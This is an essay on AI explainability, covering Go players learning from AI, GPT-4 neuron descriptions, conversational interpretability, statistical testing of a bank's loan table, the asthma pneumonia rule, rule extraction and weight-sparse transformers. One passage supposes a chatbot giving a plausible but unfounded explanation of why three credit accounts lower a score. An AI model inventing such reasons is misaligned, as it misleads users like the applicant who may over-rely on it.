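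Reports about professional Go players are mixed. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* describes them as training every day by reproducing the program's moves instead of developing a style. Lee Sedol, quoted by smatovic (2026) in *Article*, compared this to copying from an answer key. But Lee also said in September 2026 that Go had shown how quickly people's ability rises as they understand AI better and learn more from it, according to 장 (2026), in *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다[AI월드 2026]*.

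Shin Jin-seo, the world's top Go player, studies with AI for more than ten hours a day and played a match against KataGo in July 2026, with a handicap of two stones in Shin's favor. According to 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, 37.5% of Shin's moves match the program's, against an average of 28.5%. In the first game, KataGo's opening was so unusual that, by Shin's own account, two moves made all the preparation useless. Shin still made no mistakes in the opening, but the advantage of the handicap gradually shrank, and a slight error at move 90 led to defeat. Avoiding mistakes in the opening without prepared moves probably took more than memory, though one game can't show how much of that ability came from studying AI.

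### Strategies, moves and knowing when to defer

"Learning from a machine" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own test.

| What the person has learned | Where it helps | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| A strategy | New cases, without the machine | Take the machine away and give new cases |
| Particular moves | Cases already studied, and near copies of them | Compare studied cases with slightly altered ones |
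| When to defer | Any case, as long as the machine is there | See whether the person follows good advice and rejects bad advice |

Schut and colleagues ran the first test on a small scale. The physicians who diagnosed chest X-rays using advice that was sometimes wrong mostly failed the third test.

People can learn when to defer to a program without learning how it works. Commenters on *How Go players disempower themselves to AI* recall that Go programs can misjudge groups of stones that form a ring, and that a person has beaten a program by exploiting this. One sentence is enough to teach a player to distrust the program's advice about rings, and that lesson is valuable even if the player understands none of the program's other moves.

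This matters for case-based solutions because we may be able to describe briefly where a model fails even when we can't describe briefly how it succeeds. A loan officer can't learn a table with a million rows, but could learn that the rows based on a single past borrower are unreliable. If the wrong rows followed no pattern, however, the officer would have to memorise each one.

### Descriptions written by machines

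If an explanation is too long for a person to read, another machine might read it and answer questions about it. Researchers already use a similar approach to study the inside of neural networks.

In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4, then its strongest model, to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller one. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activity on each word and wrote a short description of what seemed to activate the neuron. It then used only that description to predict the neuron's activity on other passages. Each description's score was roughly the correlation between predicted and real activity, so a perfect description would score 1 and a useless one 0. A little over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about one in 300, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8.

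Better models may write better descriptions, but part of the difficulty comes from the neurons themselves. The neuron in Pythia that favoured baseball players also responded to unrelated words, so "baseball players" would be a misleading description, and a complete one would have to list those words too. Researchers have therefore moved towards describing features like those in the trace of Claude's addition, which have a single meaning more often than neurons do.

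Even descriptions with high scores can be wrong. Later in 2023, Huang and colleagues tested some of GPT-4's most confident descriptions of neurons. They found high error rates and little evidence that the neurons affected the model's output in the way the descriptions implied.

Accuracy on a balanced test can also be misleading when a feature is rare. Suppose a feature is active in one passage out of 1,000, and its description lets a reader recognise 90% of the active passages and 90% of the inactive ones. On a test with equal numbers of both, the reader would be 90% accurate. In ordinary text, the reader would pick out about 101 passages in every 1,000, and on average only 0.9 of them would activate the feature. More than 99% of the matches would be false alarms.

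### An explanation by conversation

A written description is the same for every reader. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a language model explain itself in conversation, as a teacher would. The model would keep track of what the user seems to know, offer help without waiting for the right question, and adjust its explanation to the user's replies. The user would gradually learn what to expect of the model.

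Their ideal is to teach slightly beyond what a learner can manage alone. One hypothetical example extends the AlphaZero study, on which Been Kim also worked. A chess program that could talk might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvres, and choose puzzles accordingly. It could also give a machine's concept a new name, so that it and the player could discuss the concept without forcing it into an existing chess term. The grandmasters could not ask AlphaZero why their moves were worse, and Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their moves against it.

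Kim and colleagues present their proposal without an experiment and acknowledge its limits. A conversation is an inefficient way to find everything a model does, and it relies on the model's cooperation. They recommend examining a model's internals instead when safety is at stake and the model might be deceptive. Such a method is also hard to evaluate, because each user's replies become part of the explanation. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that results which depend on the path of a conversation are hard to reproduce. Kim and colleagues suggest ending each conversation with a written summary so that people have something to compare.

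When a chatbot explains a case-based model, much depends on whether it consults the model before replying. If Omar asks what would happen if he closed one of his three credit accounts, the chatbot can look up the new profile in the bank's table and answer that his score would be 54. Anyone with the table can confirm this. If he asks why three accounts are worse than two, the table doesn't contain an answer. A chatbot trying to be helpful may still give a plausible one about the risks of borrowing, in the same tone. Omar might trust it too readily, given the over-reliance that He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju found in their loan experiment.

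### The comparison with a library

People can use a library without reading all of it because a catalogue helps them find what they need. We might hope that people could use a vast explanation in the same way, with a machine finding the relevant parts.

The comparison holds when a question concerns only a few cases and each case makes sense alone. Omar needs one entry of the bank's table, and perhaps its neighbours, and he can compare that entry with the letter he received. An engineer might use descriptions of features to find the handful that respond to medical advice, then read the passages that activate them. The comparison fails when a network's parts can't be understood separately, even if the network is small. In the invented network with three neurons, a catalogue could lead a reader to Neuron 1, but the reader couldn't work out any athlete's sport from it without the other two neurons.

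A question about all the cases at once is harder. Someone might ask whether the bank ever refuses an applicant whom it would have approved with one *more* missed payment. If a program finds two entries that show this, anyone can check them. If it finds none, people have to trust that it compared every pair correctly. This is manageable for a table with a million rows, because the program is short and other people can write their own. A language model has far too many possible inputs to go through, so a guide can report only that it found no bad case among the inputs it checked.

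A small error rate can ruin an answer of this kind, though it hardly matters for looking things up. If a guide is right about 99.9% of a million entries, it is wrong about 1,000 of them, and someone who checks 100 entries at random has a 90% chance of finding no mistake. Some questions also depend on how the entries are related. Krabbé could look up every position in the 549-move win, but each entry gave him only the next move, and he wanted to know what the moves were leading to.

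The comparison also fails when nobody can check the guide. A reader who doubts a catalogue entry can open the book. A person can check a feature's description by reading passages and altering the feature, but nobody can do this for millions of features, so a machine has to do most of the checking. In OpenAI's experiment, GPT-4 both wrote the descriptions and made the predictions that determined their scores. A high score showed that GPT-4 could use the description, but not necessarily that a person could. The outputs of two copies of a model may also agree because both copies make the same mistake.

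In chess, anyone can independently check AlphaZero's line by playing it out and seeing who wins. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that direct checks may be difficult when a model's knowledge goes beyond what any person has. Researchers could still test a guide by hiding known rules or facts in networks and counting how many of these the guide finds. A guide that did badly would not be worth using, but good results would justify some trust in it for the kinds of things people had thought to hide.

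## If no usable explanation exists, what can be done instead?

A bank with a loan table that nobody can explain still has to decide whether to use it. It could test the table on a sample of applicants, check every answer against a standard, or replace the table with a model that people can read.

### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Paracetamol has relieved pain for decades, although researchers still don't fully understand how. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu argue in *Justifiability and AI* (2026) that trust in such drugs depends less on knowing the mechanism than on clinical trials and the institutions behind them. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used medicine to defend opaque models. As Grote summarises the argument in *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), medicine and machine learning both produce tools that work before anyone knows why, so both should meet the same standard,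 preferably a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the treatment.

London also thinks that explanations can do harm when knowledge is incomplete. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, because a theory of the disease implied that this would stop the cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed that the theory was false. London would limit each model to the decisions it has proved reliable at making, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions.

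Grote objects that a drug's results carry over to new patients more dependably than a model's do. A model can fail at another hospital in the same city if the patients or the cameras are different. One model for detecting eye disease in people with diabetes did better than specialists during training, but at a hospital in Thailand it could not grade many images because the lighting was poor. Many models that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays relied on irrelevant details such as text on the image or the position of the patient's shoulders.

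Trial results for a drug probably generalize better than test results for a case-based model, because a drug does much the same thing in most bodies, even if nobody knows what that is. A trial on a few thousand people is therefore evidence about millions of others. A case-based model may have no common mechanism that connects its result for one patient to its result for the next.

### What 3,000 successful tests show

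Suppose the bank tests its table on 3,000 random applicants and finds no mistakes. If the table were wrong about a share p of applicants, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. For p = 0.1% that is just under 5%, so the bank can be 95% confident that the table is wrong about fewer than one applicant in a thousand. The same test works for any model, and the testers don't need to know what is inside it.

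But the table has a million entries, and the tests covered at most 3,000 of them, or 0.3%. If all profiles are equally common, nearly a thousand entries could still be wrong. When every entry is a separate fact, the tests give no information about which ones. To be 95% confident that no entry is wrong, the bank would have to check 950,000 of them.

Tests reach much further when cases share structure. Suppose the million answers come from a number of rules, each covering equally many profiles.

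| Source of the million answers | Profiles per rule | Share of rules that 3,000 random tests reach |
|---|---|---|
| 200 rules | 5,000 | Almost certainly all |
| 10,000 rules | 100 | About 26% |
| A million separate entries | 1 | At most 0.3% |

If each of the 200 rules is either right for all its profiles or wrong for all of them, 3,000 successful tests make it almost certain that every answer is right. The test results are identical in all three rows, so the bank has to look inside its model to find out which row describes it. Knowing which cases a model treats alike is only a partial explanation, but it can make a test far more informative.

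The calculation also assumes that future applicants resemble the ones in the test. Suppose the table is wrong about everyone in some small group, such as students with two jobs, who make up 0.05% of applicants. A set of 3,000 random tests has a 22% chance of including none of them. If the bank then opens a branch at a university and the group grows to 5% of applicants, the error rate rises a hundredfold.

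### Meeting the aims of explanation in other ways

Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people usually want an explanation for some further purpose, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination, and that there may be other ways to achieve it. An account of what caused the output might not help. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also called *Against Interpretability*, quotes Krishnan's comparison of such an account to a person answering a request for reasons by describing how their neurons are firing.

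The argument works well for discrimination by age. Age is one of the six facts in the bank's table, so a program can go through all 100,000 combinations of the other five and count how often age alone makes the difference between approval and refusal. The result is complete, and nobody has to understand why any entry says what it says. (A fact that is closely related to age could still have a similar effect, so the bank would also have to compare approval rates between age groups.)

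Babic and colleagues propose trusting a model that is reliable and justifiable, even if nobody can explain it. They argue that understanding a model doesn't guarantee trust in it. They imagine an algorithm for allocating donated organs that is simple, transparent and fair, except that it lowers the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. People who understood this algorithm would trust it less. Justifiability is harder to establish than reliability. On the account they find promising, a model is justifiable if there is an acceptable ethical case for how its use distributes benefits and harms.

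The bank might be able to make such a case for its table as a whole, for instance by showing that the table reduces defaults and so makes loans cheaper. That would justify using the table, but not refusing Omar, the applicant with three credit accounts. *All you need is…. justification* (Muralidharan and Savulescu, 2026) sets a stricter standard, that an algorithm should help people understand why its decision is correct. A pure list of cases can't meet that standard, because it contains no reasons.

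Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, accepts that validation may be enough for some medical decisions, but not for those that doctor and patient are supposed to reach together. In Holm's hypothetical example, a model recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. Her doctor knows that the model is accurate but can't tell her why it recommends this treatment over the alternatives.

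One rebuttal in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* is that patients have traditionally had a right to know a technology's benefits and risks, but not exactly how it works. That seems right for a scanner. For the woman in Holm's example, figures on how similar patients did under each treatment might be more useful than an explanation of the model, but someone would have to collect those figures.

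### Certainty without understanding

If a sample leaves too many cases untested, another option is to check them all. Mathematicians have proved some theorems this way, though the proofs don't always help people understand why the theorems are true.

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer. They listed more than a thousand arrangements of countries and showed that a smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of them. The computer confirmed that any map containing one of these arrangements needs only four colours if all smaller maps do, so no such smallest map can exist. A later proof reduced the list to 633 arrangements, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that a proof-checking program could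 verify from start to finish.

A person can follow that plan without reading the cases. It is less clear why all the cases work out, since the computer confirms them one at a time.

A proof from 2016 offers even less insight. Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if a² + b² = c², as 3, 4 and 5 do. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that it is possible to colour each whole number up to 7,824 red or blue so that no triple is all one colour, but that this is impossible for the numbers up to 7,825.

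The first half of the proof is a list of 7,824 colours, which a short program can check. The second half has to rule out more than 10²³⁵⁵ colourings. The researchers' program split the problem into about a million parts and ruled out huge numbers of colourings at once, and the record of its steps takes up about 200 terabytes. Someone reading day and night at the speed of prose, or 4 billion bits a year, would need 400,000 years to finish it. A separate program checked the record, so the result is not in serious doubt, but nobody can learn from the record why the limit is 7,825.

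Some researchers want evidence of understanding as well as a correct result. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires every 2027 submission to include a video in which an author explains the work. *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, by the program committee, gives as one reason that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The video rule concerns the author's understanding, which a proof checker can't test. The three researchers who produced the Pythagorean proof could easily explain how their search works and why its result is reliable, but they could say little about why 7,825 is the limit.

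### Tasks with no exact standard

A proof checker needs an exact statement of what counts as correct. The rules of chess provide one, and a dictionary can serve as one for a spelling program. Most tasks people give to learned models have no such statement. No formula defines a good translation or a helpful answer, and if one did, there would be less need to train a model.

The bank's table should show whether an applicant would repay, but the bank finds that out only for people it lends to. If it refuses everyone with Omar's profile, it will never discover that the entry was wrong. Even a complete record might not settle what the entry should be, because one person may repay and another with the same six facts may not.

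The bank can still check properties it can state exactly, such as whether an extra missed payment ever turns a refusal into an approval. But a table that refused everyone would pass that test, so such checks can rule out particular faults without showing that the answers are good.

People can check some answers as they arrive, such as a multiplication or a proof, but not others, such as a decision to refuse someone credit. When people can check each answer, a solution made up of many particular cases is as good as any other, and an explanation adds little.

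### A dangerous rule about asthma

Even a model that passes its tests can be dangerous to use. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* retells an example from Rich Caruana and colleagues. A team at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would develop severe complications, so that the hospital could treat low-risk patients as outpatients. Of the several methods the team tried, neural networks were the most accurate, but another method produced rules that people could read.

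One of these rules recommended sending home patients who had asthma. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the hospital routinely put these patients in intensive care, which worked so well that they rarely had complications. The rule therefore summarized the records accurately. Caruana and colleagues concluded that the neural networks must have learned the same thing, although nobody could have read it in their weights.

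Testing on more of the hospital's records would not have exposed the dangerous rule, because the asthma patients in them had also received intensive care, and so the rule would have improved the score. In a table with a million entries, the same pattern would be spread over thousands of rows. Someone who already suspected a problem with asthma could have compared those rows, but people who weren't looking for the problem were able to see it in the readable rule.

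London replies, correctly, that the model accurately predicted what happens under existing care, and that the mistake was to use it for deciding who needs care. A randomised trial of the model's advice might have revealed this mistake, but only by sending patients with asthma home, whereas reading the rule revealed it without putting any patients at risk.

The example depends on doctors knowing that asthma is dangerous. A false rule about a less familiar condition might not have stood out. People can also miss a readable model's mistakes, as participants did when they saw the exact weights of an apartment-pricing model.

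### The case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that people should use readable models for serious decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. Such an explanation may misrepresent the model, and several different ones can fit the same model. "Do you just pick the one you 'want' to be correct?" Rudin asked in Nautilus.

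Rudin also denies that readable models have to be less accurate. For example, a list of three rules based on age, sex and number of previous offences predicted new arrests in Florida about as well as COMPAS, a secret commercial formula that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Both were wrong roughly a third of the time, though. When the available facts do little to predict the outcome, a complicated model has few real exceptions to learn, so it has little advantage over a simple one.

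Some organisations accept a loss of accuracy. According to Nautilus, the IBM researcher Dmitry Malioutov offered an insurance company a neural network and a less accurate set of rules. The company chose the rules, even though every percentage point of accuracy mattered to it.

The type of model doesn't guarantee that anyone can read it. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton questions the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A person can do this on paper with five inputs, but with 10,000 the model is another long list of numbers.

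### Thousands of rules from nine neurons

Another way to get readable rules is to extract them from a network that already works. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) describes a method that produces rules with exactly the same answers as the network. Each rule has the form "if these facts hold, answer yes", and if no rule applies, the answer is no. The method finds which combinations of facts switch each neuron on or off, then combines these conditions layer by layer.

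The researchers tried it on four datasets, using networks with only nine neurons between the inputs and the output. They also made a shorter list for each network by dropping the rules that applied to no training examples.

| Task | Possible profiles | Rules in full list | Accuracy of full list | Rules in shorter list | Accuracy of shorter list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict high income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 85.4% | 553 | 85.1% |
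| Predict use of contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 64.7% | 134 | 65.4% |
| Predict nursery admission | 12,960 | 280 | 98.8% | 242 | 98.5% |
| Judge whether a car is acceptable | 1,728 | 182 | 96.2% | 163 | 94.2% |

For income, more than 12,000 of the rules add only 0.3 percentage points of accuracy. An ordinary decision tree, trained without the network, reached 84.3%. Someone who only wants to predict income well therefore loses very little accuracy by using a simpler model.

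The income network has about 277 adjustable numbers, so the full list of rules is much longer than the network it describes, though each rule is easy to read. Part of the length comes from the method, which always considers the facts in the same order and so splits some rules into several. Lal and Mithal leave this problem for future work.

The shorter lists are also least faithful where the networks make mistakes. For cars, the list of 163 rules agreed with the network 94.5% of the time, but only 53.8% of the time on cars the network misjudged. For nursery admissions, agreement fell from 98.5% to 53.1%. Judging by the percentages, the two lower figures rest on only about 13 and 32 mistakes, so they are imprecise. Still, a rule that matched no training example covers unusual cases, where a network is likely to go wrong.

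### Networks with most of their connections removed

Researchers can also train a network to be easier to read from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) describe small language models that OpenAI trained on computer code. After each training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was left, so each neuron had few connections.

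The researchers then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. For example, the circuit for closing quoted text with the right mark, single or double, has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later part of the model uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the quoted text.

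Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the text so far and produces two if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues realised that this should fail on long lists. Two opening brackets in ten pieces of text average 0.2, but two in a hundred average only 0.02, less than a single bracket in ten. The model did fail on long nested lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The explanation led the researchers to a failure that a random test with few long lists could easily have missed.

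Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the strongest models. For a model of fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. A larger model can improve both, but the researchers could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists this as a challenge.

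The three circuits that the researchers interpreted by hand were also among the simplest, and each took about a day of work. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested sparse models more broadly by sampling individual weights. They removed one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short description of those places. To test the description on new text, they restored the weight only where the description applied and measured how much of its effect came back. They also checked that restoring it everywhere else brought back little.

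| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable short description |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, trained on code | 15% |
| A second sparse model, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| An ordinary model of the same design, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but at least 85% of the remaining weights still have no short description that passes the test. Many of those weights have almost no effect on the model. About a quarter of the weights with larger effects in the sparse models had a description that passed. A passing description covers only when a weight matters, not what it contributes, and some descriptions are themselves lists, such as the numbers 200, 201, 202 and so on.

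### When the task itself consists of exceptions

Sparse training can separate facts that an ordinary network mixes together, but it can't reduce the number of facts. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply. Babic and colleagues note that a simple model as good as a complex one may not exist. If the exceptions to a rule have no pattern, a short model has to get some of them wrong because it has no room to list them all.

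A long model can still be readable one case at a time, like a telephone directory. Grote discusses a neural network for reading mammograms that imitates how radiologists reason from earlier cases. It compares parts of a new image with parts of old ones, and a doctor can look at both and judge whether the resemblance is medically relevant, without knowing the other cases. This works because a radiologist already knows what to look for, whereas a loan officer comparing Omar with past borrowers may not.

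The bank could also force its table to follow a general rule that people can rely on. Rudin counts such constraints as one way to make a model readable. Suppose the bank requires that an extra credit account never raises an applicant's score. The table may still have a million irregular entries, but Omar and Petra could no longer receive opposite advice about opening an account, because it would never help either of them. If borrowers with five accounts do repay more often than those with four, the constraint will make the table less accurate, and the bank can measure by how much.

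Finally, the bank could use a short rule and keep the exceptions in a separate list, as spelling books do. This takes as much space as before, but it lets the bank tell Omar which part decided his case. If the rule refused him, he can read it and apply it to himself. If the rule would have approved him but a listed exception overruled it, he knows which exception to challenge, and the bank can look up how many borrowers that exception was based on.
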